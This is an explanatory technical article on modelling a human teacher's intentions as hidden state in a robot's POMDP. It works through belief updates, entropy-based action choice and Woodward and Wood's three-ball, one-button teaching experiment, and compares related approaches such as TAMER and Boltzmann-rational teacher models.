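# Modelling a human teacher inside a robot's decision process: intentions as hidden state and signals as observations

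## Why teaching a robot is a problem of hidden information

A person teaching a robot a household task (the teacher) knows what they want done, but the robot has to infer it from the teacher's button presses, corrections, words and silences. One way to do this is to treat the task as a hidden variable and the teacher's behavior as evidence about it, then have the robot act on the resulting probabilities. Roboticists usually write this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting over time when part of the situation is hidden. A signal is anything the teacher does, or fails to do, that the robot can observe.

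Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP*, break the task of setting a table into relations between two objects: the plate goes zero inches from the placemat, the fork one inch from the plate, and the spoon one inch from the fork. The robot can see the cutlery, but not which object the teacher wants moved, which object it belongs next to, or how far apart the two should be. If the teacher has only an "approve" button, the robot can't tell from a press which of these things the teacher approves of.

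Woodward and Wood also separate task communication, in which the robot finds out what the task is, from task execution, in which it carries out a task it already has. The same movement can occur in both. A robot might slide a fork towards a plate to carry out its task or, much like asking a question, to see how the teacher responds. In the second case, the movement can be useful even if the fork ends up in the wrong place, provided the response helps the robot work out what the task is.

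### From visible states to hidden ones

The POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of world states, a set of actions, a transition model T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that scores action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state description has to include anything from the past that still matters.

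A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards over time. These rewards are usually discounted, meaning that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, while at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

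An MDP assumes that the agent always knows its current state, though it may be very uncertain what its actions will do. This assumption fails in teaching because the state includes facts that a camera can't show, such as "the teacher wants the fork one inch from the plate". A POMDP therefore adds a set of observations and an observation model O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. In Woodward and Wood's version, the state includes the details of the task and potentially the teacher's state of mind, the actions are anything the robot can do to communicate (words, gestures, movements), and the observations are the teacher's signals.

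Since the robot can't look up the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state it might be in. A single best guess would not be enough. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot lost in an office building, nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. It should probably go and read a sign, but it can only work that out if it keeps track of its uncertainty. They also note that a properly computed belief holds everything useful in the robot's history, so a full log of past actions and observations would add no information about where it is now.

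The model does not distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this a strength because nearly every action does both to some degree. For example, stopping to ask a question delays arrival, and driving forward can reveal a dead end.

### Updating the belief

After taking action a and observing o, the robot replaces its belief b with a new belief b′:

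b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum on the right of the numerator applies the transition model to the old belief, which gives the probability of each state before the robot takes the new observation into account. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

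Suppose the teacher wants either the fork or the spoon moved, and the robot initially considers each equally likely. The robot points at the fork, and the teacher presses the approval button within the next couple of seconds. For illustration, say that a teacher who wants the fork does this with probability 0.6, and a teacher who wants the spoon does it by accident with probability 0.05. The task stays the same while the robot points, so the sum over old states reduces to the old belief.

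| What the teacher wants moved | Belief before | Probability of a press | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.92 |
| Spoon | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.325, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A press is twelve times as likely if the fork is right as if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds on the fork by twelve. A second press would raise the odds to 144 to 1. Silence is also evidence, because if the teacher had not pressed, the belief in the fork would have dropped to about 0.30.

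The transition model matters when the hidden state changes. Kaelbling and colleagues use a row of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A robot that begins with equal belief in the three ordinary squares, steps east and does not see the goal then has beliefs of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 in those squares, from west to east. If it steps east again and still does not see the goal, its beliefs become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. In teaching, the teacher's state of mind changes, though the task usually stays the same.

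### Measuring uncertainty

Entropy puts a number on how uncertain a belief is:

H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) · log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. The even belief over fork and spoon has an entropy of −(0.5 · log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 · log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities. The lopsided belief after one press, 0.92 against 0.08, has an entropy of about 0.39 bits, and a belief that is certain has an entropy of zero.

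Woodward and Wood use the entropy of the robot's belief as its cost, whereas an ordinary POMDP attaches rewards to states and actions. Their reason is that what matters in communication is whether it succeeds, whatever the task turns out to be. The robot then prefers actions whose likely responses will leave it less uncertain. But entropy measures only confidence, so a robot 99 per cent sure of the wrong fork has a very low cost. Only a sound observation model makes that outcome rare.

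### A press as reward or as evidence

All of this depends on treating a button press as information about the task. Much of the earlier work on teachable agents treated it instead as a reward, something for the agent to get more of, and this choice changes what the robot does.

Suppose the robot that pointed at the fork and got one press also does not know whether the correct object belongs beside the plate or beside the glass, and considers both equally likely. It can point at the fork again or slide the fork up to the plate. A robot that treats the press as a reward and picks the action with the highest predicted reward will point again, because pointing at the fork is the only action that has been rewarded. If the robot instead treats the press as evidence, it will slide the fork, because it expects to learn more that way. Pointing again would lower the entropy of its belief by about 0.07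 bits on average. Sliding the fork to the plate would lower it by about 0.28 bits, assuming the teacher presses with probability 0.6 when object and place are both right and 0.05 otherwise.

This is a little unfair to the reward reading, because a teacher bored with watching the robot point would presumably start to criticise it. Knox and Stone (2009) rely on such criticism in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Their system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict how strongly the trainer will praise or punish each action in each state, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. It adjusts its model by comparing each signal with the prediction, but makes no adjustment when no signal arrives, since the trainer may have looked away or may have been satisfied and stopped. TAMER has no separate exploration mechanism,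 because Knox and Stone argue that a good trainer will punish a bad action until some other action looks better.

TAMER also worked when nine people used it to train agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs per trainer, the agents were clearing about 66 lines a game by their third game. The other learning methods in Knox and Stone's comparison were clearing five lines or fewer by then, although some later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines a game after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, agents trained by nineteen people beat a well-tuned autonomous learner for the first five episodes, before the learner caught up.

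TAMER does model the teacher in some respects. It doesn't add up rewards over time as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and UT Austin's description of the project gives it a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects, so each signal directly labels recent behaviour. TAMER also partly infers which actions a signal refers to. Actions in Mountain Car came about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge them individually, so the system spread the credit for each signal over recent actions according to the probability that each was the target, assuming a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. But TAMER represents the task only through the praise it predicts, so it has no measure of which details of the task are still uncertain and no incentive to resolve them.

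That hardly matters for Mountain Car, and Woodward and Wood agree. They think that when a person is teaching a low-level control skill, it is appropriate to treat the signal as part of the reward, and inefficient to stop and ask questions. They argue for treating signals as evidence in tasks like setting a table, which have a few discrete details that a well-chosen action can settle. They make the same complaint about Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated kitchen in which people trained a virtual robot by giving it rewards. The robot kept performing the whole task as best it knew, with some noise, when it could have tried only the part it was unsure of.

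The robot in Sophie's Kitchen used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, and added the person's rewards to those from the environment. The method assumes that a reward concerns something the robot has already done, but Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people also gave rewards to steer what the robot would do next. A teacher who sees the gripper drifting towards the fork may press the button to mean "yes, go on". A robot that treats the press as a reward for its last action will credit whatever it did just before, perhaps a glance at the spoon. Thomaz and Breazeal altered the robot so that people could give it guidance, and in a second user study they reported significant improvements on several measures of learning. Their change was specific to that robot. A POMDP can include "encouraging the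 next action" as one more possible meaning of a press, with its own probability.

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) compares the two readings more directly. People trained an animated dog over the internet to run towards rats that approached a cornfield from twelve points. One version of the dog used praise and punishment as evidence about which behaviour the trainer had in mind, allowing for trainer error. Two others treated the same signals as the numbers +1 and −1 and averaged them. The evidence-based learner got all twelve responses right in 53 per cent of sessions, against 17 and 19 per cent for the numerical ones. The design does not isolate the cause of this large gap, because the numerical learners summed every signal in an episode while the evidence-based one kept only the last, which let trainers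 correct a mistaken signal. Only 71 of the 126 users finished training at least one dog. Each rat was also a separate decision, so the study provides little evidence about tasks in which the robot has to plan several steps ahead.

### Where the hidden-state approach came from

Researchers put a person's intentions into the hidden part of a POMDP for spoken dialogue before they did so for teaching. *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) describes a robot that had to cope with noisy and ambiguous utterances. Earlier dialogue managers had used MDPs whose state described the system. Roy and colleagues made the user's intentions the state and treated speech as uncertain evidence about them. With the same amount of noise, their manager made fewer mistakes than an MDP manager, and it adjusted its policy automatically as speech recognition got worse.

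Robots for nursing homes and a robotic wheelchair followed the same pattern. Gopalan and Tellex note in *Modeling and Solving Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks Using POMDPs* that these settings were narrow, since only the robot could change the physical world and its observations of the user were keywords. Specifying the model has also remained difficult. Doshi and Roy observe in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management* that a dialogue POMDP needs an accurate model of the user, including what the user might say, and that its many parameters are hard to specify from domain knowledge.

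In *Designing POMDP Models of Socially Situated Tasks*, Broz, Nourbakhsh and Simmons (2011) extended the idea from conversation to social interaction more generally. They again treated the human's intention as an unobservable part of the state, and they represented the robot's own intentions in its rewards. They wrote rules relating people's behaviour to their intentions, then modified the transition probabilities using data from pairs of humans interacting.

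Woodward and Wood applied this approach to teaching in 2012. Robots that learned from simple approval signals already existed, but Woodward and Wood thought most had their own representations and ad hoc rules for inference and choosing actions. They proposed the POMDP as a common framework. Their model treated the task as hidden and added a second hidden variable for what the teacher meant by each signal. They tested it on a virtual robot with three balls to move and a teacher who could only press the space bar.

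## A complete example: three balls, one button and an unknown task

Woodward and Wood tested their formulation on a problem small enough to describe in full. A screen shows a square, which is the robot, and three circles, which are balls. The teacher knows that one particular ball belongs at a particular distance from another, but can communicate this to the robot only by pressing the space bar. The task amounts to one step of setting a table, with balls in place of cutlery. They chose the space bar because a press carries very little information, so the robot has to infer its meaning from context. They thought a production robot should probably also take in speech, gestures and body language.

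### What the robot sees and does

The robot can light a ball, turn the light off, pick a ball up, put it down, slide one ball nearer to or further from another, or do nothing. Lighting a ball serves as the question "move this one?", and lighting a second ball while holding the first serves as "next to this one?". There are four possible distances, and each slide moves a ball by one step, so a ball moving to the furthest distance passes through the others and the teacher can approve of any of them. Once the robot settles on a hypothesis about the task, it arranges the balls to match and displays the word "Final".

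In each half-second step, the robot observes either a press or no press, then acts. Doing nothing counts as an action, which the robot can choose, for instance, to give the teacher time to react. The robot always knows where the balls are, and its movements never fail, so all of its uncertainty is about the teacher.

### What the robot has to infer

Three hidden variables describe the task: which ball to move, which ball to place it next to (the reference ball), and how far apart the two should be. With three choices for the first, two for the second and four for the third, there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible tasks. The robot's initial belief assigns them equal probability, so its entropy is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The task stays the same throughout a trial.

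A fourth hidden variable, M, stands for the teacher's state of mind, and it can change at every step. It has five possible values.

| Value of M | Meaning | What the robot observes |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The teacher has no reason to press yet | No press |
| Mistake | The teacher presses by accident | Press |
| That ball | The teacher approves of the ball to move | Press |
| That reference | The teacher approves of the reference ball | Press |
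| That distance | The teacher approves of the distance | Press |

The last three values are communicative intentions, meaning what a particular signal is about. If the robot has just slid ball 1 up to ball 2, the teacher may be approving of ball 2 as the reference or of the distance between the balls. A robot that settles on one interpretation too early could look for the wrong thing.

The state also has to contain some memory, because a teacher's next press depends on the past few seconds. Woodward and Wood say, for example, that people typically wait one to five seconds before pressing again. They therefore add variables such as when each ball was last lit and when the teacher last approved of the ball to move.

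The time of the last approval is hidden because a press may have meant something other than approval of the ball. The belief must therefore cover more than the combinations of 24 tasks and five states of mind. Three presses, each with four possible meanings, allow up to 64 readings of the history for each task, although the model gives many of them zero probability. Tracking these readings lets the robot reinterpret an earlier press based on what the teacher does later.

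### How a press carries information

The observation model for this problem contains no randomness at all:

P(press | M) = 0 if M is waiting, and 1 otherwise

The robot cannot read the full hidden state directly from what it observes. Four different values of M produce the same press, so a press only rules out waiting. If there is no press, the robot knows that M is waiting, but the teacher could still want any of the 24 tasks. Woodward and Wood note that a faulty key would require a probabilistic observation model.

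The transition model gives the probability that M takes each value at the next step, given the task and what the robot has been doing. In the belief update, the observation model only rules out states that don't fit what the robot observed, and the transition model determines how much weight each remaining state gets.

Woodward and Wood set the chance of an accidental press in the robot's model at 0.005 per step, whatever the robot is doing. At two steps a second, that means one accident every 100 seconds on average, or a 26 per cent chance of at least one in a half-minute trial.

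The chance of a deliberate press depends on timing. If the robot lights the right ball, the chance that the teacher approves of it at each step rises from zero to 0.1 over two seconds. After the light goes off, the chance falls back over another two seconds, since the teacher may still be reacting. It also resets once the teacher has approved, because people rarely press again straight away. Approval of the reference ball and of the distance follows similar curves. The remaining probability, after mistakes and approvals, is the chance that the teacher waits.

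### One press and a long silence

To simplify the update, suppose the robot is only trying to find out which ball to move and gives each ball a probability of 1/3. It has kept ball 1 lit long enough for the chance of approval to reach its peak, and a press can only be an accident or an approval of the lit ball. At the next step, the teacher presses the button. The chance of that press was 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105 if ball 1 is right (approval plus accident), and 0.005 if it is wrong.

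| Explanation of the press | Prior × probability of the press | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| Ball 1 is right and the teacher approves of it | 1/3 × 0.100 = 0.0333 | 0.87 |
| Ball 1 is right but the press was an accident | 1/3 × 0.005 = 0.0017 | 0.04 |
| Ball 1 is wrong and the press was an accident | 2/3 × 0.005 = 0.0033 | 0.09 |

The robot's belief in ball 1 is the sum of the first two rows, about 0.91. The probability that the press was a mistake is the sum of the last two, about 0.13. The two sums overlap because the teacher's finger can slip while the right ball happens to be lit. The entropy over all 24 tasks falls only from 4.6 bits to about 3.5, because the robot still knows nothing about the reference ball or the distance.

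Now suppose the robot picks up ball 1 and starts trying out places to put it, and the teacher does nothing. Assume that if ball 1 were right, the teacher would have had something to approve of at every step, with probability 0.1. Silence then has a probability of 0.895 if ball 1 is right and 0.995 if it is wrong, so each silent step multiplies the odds on ball 1 by about 0.90. The odds start at 10.5 to 1, and after n silent steps they are:

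odds = 10.5 × (0.895 / 0.995)ⁿ

After 10 steps the belief in ball 1 has fallen to 0.78. It drops below one half at the 23rd step, 11.5 seconds after the press. By then, the probability that the press was a mistake has risen from 0.13 to 0.54. Each silent step is only weak evidence against ball 1, but together they outweigh the press, which was 21 times as likely if the ball was right as if it was wrong.

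Woodward and Wood describe a trial that went much like this, though more slowly. Three seconds in, the teacher mistakenly pressed the space bar while ball 1 was lit, although ball 1 had no part in the task. The robot became much more confident that ball 1 was the ball to move, and at four seconds it picked the ball up. It then lit ball 2 and ball 3, but got no further presses that would fit a task involving ball 1. At 36 seconds it put ball 1 down and went back to looking for the ball to move.

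Recovery in that trial took about three times as long as in the simplified calculation. One likely reason is that silence while ball 2 is lit counts only against the tasks that put ball 1 next to ball 2, so the robot has to try ball 3 as well. That alone would double the wait to 46 steps, or 23 seconds. The chance of approval also has to build up again every time a new light comes on.

The robot's entropy can rise while it recovers from a mistaken press, even though its belief is becoming more accurate. In the simplified example, entropy goes from about 3.5 bits just after the mistaken press back up to 4.5 bits after 23 silent steps. In several of the actual trials, entropy also rose a good deal before falling again, and Woodward and Wood attribute these rises to mistaken presses.

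### Choosing the next action

At each step, the robot takes the action that gives the lowest total expected entropy over the next five steps (2.5 seconds). It computes the entropy from the probabilities of the 24 tasks alone, after summing over everything else in the hidden state. Finding out why the teacher pressed the button is therefore useful only to the extent that it helps identify the task.

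The general form of the calculation appears in a companion paper by Woodward and Wood (2012), *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, which proposes going further and treating the teacher as an agent with beliefs about the robot:

EUₜ(bₜ) = R(bₜ) + γ · maxₐ Σₒ P(o | bₜ, a) · EUₜ₊₁(bₜ₊₁)

Here EU is expected utility, b is the belief, and R(b) is the negative of its entropy, so a high utility means low uncertainty. For each available action, the robot computes what its belief would be after a press and after no press, then repeats the process from each of those beliefs. At the last step, it scores each belief by its entropy alone. It then works backwards, averaging over the two observations according to their probabilities and picking the best action at each earlier step. The discount factor γ is 1, so uncertainty two seconds from now counts as much as uncertainty now.

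If four actions are available at every step, there are eight combinations of action and observation, so five steps give 8⁵ = 32,768 paths. A computer can evaluate these in half a second, but each further step of lookahead multiplies the number of paths by eight.

The 2.5-second horizon is just long enough for the teacher to react. If the chance of approval rises linearly, a robot that lights the right ball has about a 31 per cent chance of getting an approving press within five steps, but only about 7 per cent within two. A robot that looked only one second ahead would therefore calculate little benefit from lighting any ball.

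In most trials the robot became sure of the ball first, then the reference ball, then the distance. The action rule doesn't specify this order, which presumably arises because the robot can't slide a ball before picking it up, and because a press about distance means little until the robot knows which balls are involved.

When one of the 24 tasks has a probability above 0.98, the robot stops asking questions, moves the balls into place and displays "Final". This threshold makes it cautious. If it is certain about both balls, considers the four distances equally likely and gets a press at the peak approval rate, its belief in the current distance rises from 0.25 to only 0.875. A second press there raises it to 0.993. In the experiment, the robot always explored other distances after a first press at the right one, and it displayed "Final" only after a second press. Woodward and Wood presume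 that it was checking that the first press wasn't a mistake.

### The experiment with 22 teachers

Woodward and Wood recruited 26 students, aged 18 to 31, and paid them $10 each. On average, the students rated their familiarity with artificial intelligence at 3.4 out of 7. Four, picked at random, acted as hidden operators who controlled the robot with a mouse. The other 22 were teachers, who each taught one task to the POMDP robot and one to a robot controlled by an operator, in random order and without being told which was which.

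At the start of each trial, the teacher got a card that specified the arrangement to teach. The operators, like the POMDP, had to infer the arrangement from the presses alone. When the robot displayed "Final", the teacher wrote down whether it had got the task right and rated its intelligence in that trial from 1 to 10.

According to the teachers, both the POMDP robot and the operators got the task right in every trial. The POMDP robot took longer, although its entropy was close to zero within a minute in all 22 of its trials. Woodward and Wood attributed part of the delay to the 0.98 threshold, since operators often displayed "Final" after a single press at the right distance. They also thought some of their assumptions about teachers were probably inaccurate.

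The mean intelligence rating was 8.26 for the POMDP robot and 9.30 for the operators. Woodward and Wood say that this difference is not significant. That is a little surprising, because all but one of the teachers rated the operator's robot at least as highly as the POMDP robot. If nine or more of the 22 gave the two robots different ratings, the difference would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a simple sign test. It seems safer to conclude that teachers found the POMDP robot quite intelligent but generally less so than a person.

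The robot also inferred what individual presses meant. For every press in the 22 POMDP trials, Woodward and Wood compared the probability the robot gave to the true meaning when the press happened with the probability it gave at the end of the trial. For all three kinds of approval and for mistakes, the average final probability was close to 1. The change was largest for mistakes, which the robot at first considered unlikely. The true meanings are labels added after the trials, so they are partly a matter of interpretation, though it is usually obvious when someone has pressed the button for a ball that isn't on their card.

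Twenty-two correct answers out of 22 is a good result, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of the error rate. A robot that got 13 per cent of tasks wrong would still get all 22 right about one time in twenty. Still, 22 is a fair number of teachers for this kind of research. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) observe in *GUIDE* that most studies of learning from real-time human feedback have had fewer than ten participants, often including the people who designed the system.

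### What the result depends on

Woodward and Wood compared their robot only with human operators. They did not test a robot that followed a fixed script, such as lighting each ball in turn until the teacher presses, then doing the same for the reference ball and the distance. This script would need at most nine questions (three balls, two reference balls and four distances), and asking for every answer twice would protect it against most accidents. It might have done about as well. The experiment shows that a POMDP can produce sensible teaching behaviour without a script, but not that planning to reduce entropy beats simpler methods.

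The robot could also represent every task it might be given. Every card specified one of the 24 arrangements, so the right answer always had some probability from the start. If a teacher had wanted two balls moved, or one ball placed halfway between the other two, the model could not have represented that goal, and the robot would have had to interpret the button presses as approval of something else or as accidents.

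The teachers could judge success fairly reliably because they only had to compare the screen with the card in front of them. That comparison was simple because the task was so easy to specify. Someone teaching a robot to tidy a room may not know exactly what they want until they see it done, which would make their verdict harder to interpret.

A larger world requires much more computation. With ten objects instead of three balls, and the same four distances, there are 10 × 9 × 4 = 360 possible relations between two objects. A task of three such relations in order has over 46 million possibilities if the robot considers them all together. It could avoid this by learning one relation at a time, and Woodward and Wood suggest building tasks like setting a table from single movements. But they had not yet tried chains of movements, and they describe processing as a significant problem for POMDPs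 in complex domains. They hoped to address it with server clusters and graphics cards.

The human model contains all of the robot's assumptions about the teacher. Woodward and Wood set its numbers by intuition, including the 0.005 chance of an accident and the shape of the approval curves. In the simplified calculations, changing only the chance of an accident makes the robot behave quite differently. The last column assumes that the robot already knows both balls and only has to tell the four distances apart.

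| Assumed chance of an accident per step | Belief in ball 1 after one press | Silent steps until belief falls below one half | Presses needed to settle the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 44 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.91 | 23 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 4 | 5 |

A robot that assumes accidents are very rare finishes quickly but takes about twice as long to recover when one happens. A robot that assumes they are common gives up on a ball after two seconds of silence and needs five presses to be sure of a distance. The operators often stopped after one press, so they behaved more like the robot in the first row. They may have trusted the teachers more, or they may have accepted less than 98 per cent confidence. The threshold and the accident rate both affect how many presses the robot asks for, so we can't tell their effects apart from the completion times.

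Timing is also difficult to set by hand. Zhang and colleagues note that studies report inconsistent values for the time window linking a person's feedback to the behaviour it refers to. To avoid this problem, they had people move a mouse continuously to show how well the agent was doing, and assumed one constant delay for everyone. This avoids deciding which action each press refers to, but the teacher has to watch and judge the whole time.

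Some evidence suggests that a rough timing model is much better than none. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) treats the delay of human feedback as random, with an assumed probability distribution. Feedback could make learning worse when the algorithm took each signal as immediate. An algorithm that allowed for a delay succeeded, even though the actual distribution differed from the assumed one. That was a different kind of learner, so the result may not carry over to a POMDP, but it suggests that Woodward and Wood's two-second curves didn't have to be exactly right.

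### Learning the numbers from people

Woodward and Wood wanted to replace their intuitions with data, and were already fitting the model's parameters to logs of people teaching robots that other people controlled. The operator trials in their experiment provide this kind of log. Since the teachers weren't told who was controlling the robot, they had little reason to treat it differently when the controller was a person. But if operators usually finish after one press, the logs will contain few examples of teachers pressing a second time at the right distance, and the POMDP robot relies on those second presses.

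In the companion paper, Woodward and Wood suggest that researchers could also set such parameters from experiments in which one person teaches another. Their examples are a student's attention span and how often a teacher misspeaks. Later robots would keep adjusting these values over many interactions with people. Broz and colleagues had already modified a POMDP's transition probabilities with data from pairs of humans, so the idea was practical at the time.

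In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Decision-Making Models for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah still say that specifying the parameters of such models is challenging and requires significant effort from the developer. Their framework, AdaCoRL, is meant to reduce that effort. It deals with human-robot collaboration on tasks whose objectives the robot already knows, so it does not address the hidden task that makes the three-ball problem difficult.

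Woodward later tried working without a hand-written human model. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together on a game in which both players collect objects on a five-by-five grid. One network, the "principal", stood in for the human and could see which of two kinds of object to collect. The other, the "assistant", had to find this out by watching the principal. Both gained a point whenever either of them collected the right kind of object and lost a point for the wrong kind.

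Nobody told the assistant what the principal's movements meant, but it learned to use them. In a version that penalised the principal for moving, it even learned from the principal staying still. In another version, the assistant learned to get information by moving to where the principal could see it, and the principal answered by stepping closer if the nearby object was one to collect. This resembles lighting a ball and waiting for a press, except that the two networks learned both the question and the answer during training.

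Woodward and colleagues then had ten people take the principal's place. They scored an average of 4.2 points a game with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the two networks scored 4.6 together. In 12 per cent of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. In the other games, people with the assistant did as well as the two networks, so the problem was inferring the task, not working together afterwards. Woodward and colleagues attribute the problem to the assistant having adapted too closely to its training partner. It had in effect learned its model of a human from a network, and some people moved in ways the model didn't fit.

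### A cost other than uncertainty

In his Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, Woodward (2012) presents the same framework and claims that a user experiment validates it. Teachers in that experiment again communicate a single object movement through approval signals, so it provides no evidence about longer tasks or richer signals.

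Woodward and Wood planned to include chains of movements and to have the robot use the teacher's gaze and pointing gestures. They expected that a robot with gaze in its observation model would start looking at the teacher's face without being programmed to, because knowing what the teacher is looking at reduces entropy.

Woodward and Wood also wanted to replace entropy as the cost function. It rewards the robot for finding out what the task is but not for doing it, so a robot that is already certain of the task has nothing left to gain. In the experiment, a separate rule made the robot arrange the balls and display "Final". They wanted one formulation to cover everything the robot does, so that it would switch between learning a task and carrying it out at the best moments.

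Woodward and Wood suggested using the cost to the human, as the human would judge it. The robot can't observe this either, so it would be another hidden variable to infer from the teacher's behaviour. With this cost, the robot would still ask questions, but only when the answers might help it serve the person better. In their example, a robot infers that a chore is painful for someone and learns how to do it so that the person no longer has to.

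This is much harder to specify than entropy, which the robot can compute from its own belief. The companion paper leaves open what the right objective is, how to measure success if the aim is to please the human, and whether a signal from the teacher should ever count as part of the robot's utility, which it never did in the three-ball experiment.

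## What a model of the teacher has to contain

A robot's model of a human teacher contains hidden variables that describe the teacher and what they want, a rule for how those variables change, and a rule that gives the probability of each signal for each combination of values. In the three-ball experiment, the task and the teacher's state of mind were hidden, only the state of mind could change, and every state of mind except waiting produced a press.

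Woodward and Wood had some freedom in where to put each assumption. They put reaction times, accidents and the reluctance to press twice into their rule for how the hidden state changes, but they could instead have made the probability of a press depend on how long a ball had been lit. The robot would have drawn the same conclusions as long as every sequence of presses kept the same probability. Leaving out a variable is more serious, because the robot will then attribute the teacher's behaviour to the variables it does have.

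### What the robot can't see

| Hidden variable | What it describes | A signal the robot misreads without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task, or reward parameters | What the teacher wants done, often written as weights on features such as distance or tidiness | The teacher keeps turning a table the other way, and a robot that thinks it already knows the goal takes this for stubbornness |
| Current subgoal | The part of the task the teacher is working on now | The teacher waves a spoon away because they want the plates down first, and the robot concludes that the spoon doesn't belong on the table |
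| Communicative intention | What a particular signal is about | The teacher approves of the fork, and the robot thinks they approve of its position |
| Beliefs about the world | What the teacher thinks is true, including what the robot can do | The teacher looks for a spoon in the fork drawer, and the robot brings a fork |
| Skill | How reliably the teacher can do what they intend | A teacher with unsteady hands puts a knife down crooked, and the robot copies the angle |
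| Attention | Whether the teacher is watching | The teacher is reading a message, and the robot takes their silence as disapproval |
| Trust | How far the teacher expects the robot to succeed | The teacher stops the robot from lifting a wine glass, and it concludes that the glass should stay |
| Willingness to adapt | How readily the teacher goes along with the robot's way of doing things | The teacher gives in to save time, and the robot records this as their preference |

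Several of these variables can often explain the same signal. A teacher who stops the robot from lifting a wine glass may want the glass left there, may want the plates moved first, or may expect the robot to drop it. The robot can only tell these explanations apart by what the teacher does in other situations. A teacher who expects the robot to drop the glass will probably still let it move a plastic bottle, while one who wants the plates moved first will stop it from taking the bottle too, but will let it take the glass once the plates are gone.

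The variables also change at different speeds. A communicative intention lasts about as long as the signal, while skill may improve over days of practice. *CANINE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks skill as a hidden variable, although in this case the robot teaches the person. A robot guide dog coaches a person with impaired vision to walk through a doorway. The system estimates the person's skill at reaching the door, opening it and entering the room, using only noisy results such as completion times. It represents its belief about each skill as a bell curve, which it widens a little before taking in a new result because the person may have changed since the last attempt.

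Suppose the system estimates that someone will take 40 seconds to open the door, with a standard deviation of 10. The model also includes drift with a standard deviation of 3, and noise in each timing with a standard deviation of 8. Adding the drift variance to the estimate's variance gives 100 + 9 = 109, and the noise variance is 64. If the next attempt takes 28 seconds, the estimate moves 109 / (109 + 64), or 63 per cent, of the way towards it, to about 32.4 seconds. Without the drift term, the estimate's variance would keep shrinking with each attempt, so the estimate would stay close to an old average and recent attempts would hardly change it.

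A robot can't track everything about its teacher. The 24 tasks in the three-ball problem, five levels of willingness to adapt, seven levels of trust and a yes-or-no variable for attention make 1,680 combinations, even without a record of earlier presses. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a survey, notes that humanoid robots often have to hold beliefs over many continuous quantities, which makes exact POMDP solutions impractical. Designers often use a fast filter to estimate the person's intent and a controller that plans a short way ahead instead. They can also leave out any variable that wouldn't change what the robot does. For example, a robot that carries nothing breakable may not need to estimate how much the person trusts it.

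### Treating behaviour as a choice

Woodward and Wood set the chance of a press directly. That is manageable for one button, but a teacher who can move the fork, push the robot's arm or choose between two table settings has far too many possible signals for this. A common alternative is to derive the probabilities from what the teacher stands to gain. A Boltzmann-rational teacher chooses better options more often, according to this rule:

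P(c | θ) = exp(β · Q(c, θ)) / Σ꜀′ exp(β · Q(c′, θ))

Here θ is the task, c is the option the teacher chose, and Q(c, θ) is how good that option is if the task is θ. The sum runs over all the options. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the teacher picks the best one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost never make a mistake.

Suppose the teacher wants either the fork or the spoon moved, and the robot considers both equally likely. If they want the fork moved, picking it up is worth 1 more than picking up the spoon. If they want the spoon moved, the difference is reversed. At β = 1, the teacher picks up the fork with probability e / (e + 1) = 0.73 if they want it moved and 0.27 if they want the spoon moved. When the robot sees them pick up the fork, its belief that they want the fork moved becomes 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73. At β = 3, the same choice would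 raise that belief to 0.95.

Each such choice multiplies the odds by e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 3. A second choice of the fork would raise the belief to 0.88 at β = 1 or 0.998 at β = 3. Only the product of β and the difference in value matters, so doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β. A β of 3 is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the values is fixed. If β is wrong, the robot will draw conclusions that are too strong or too weak.

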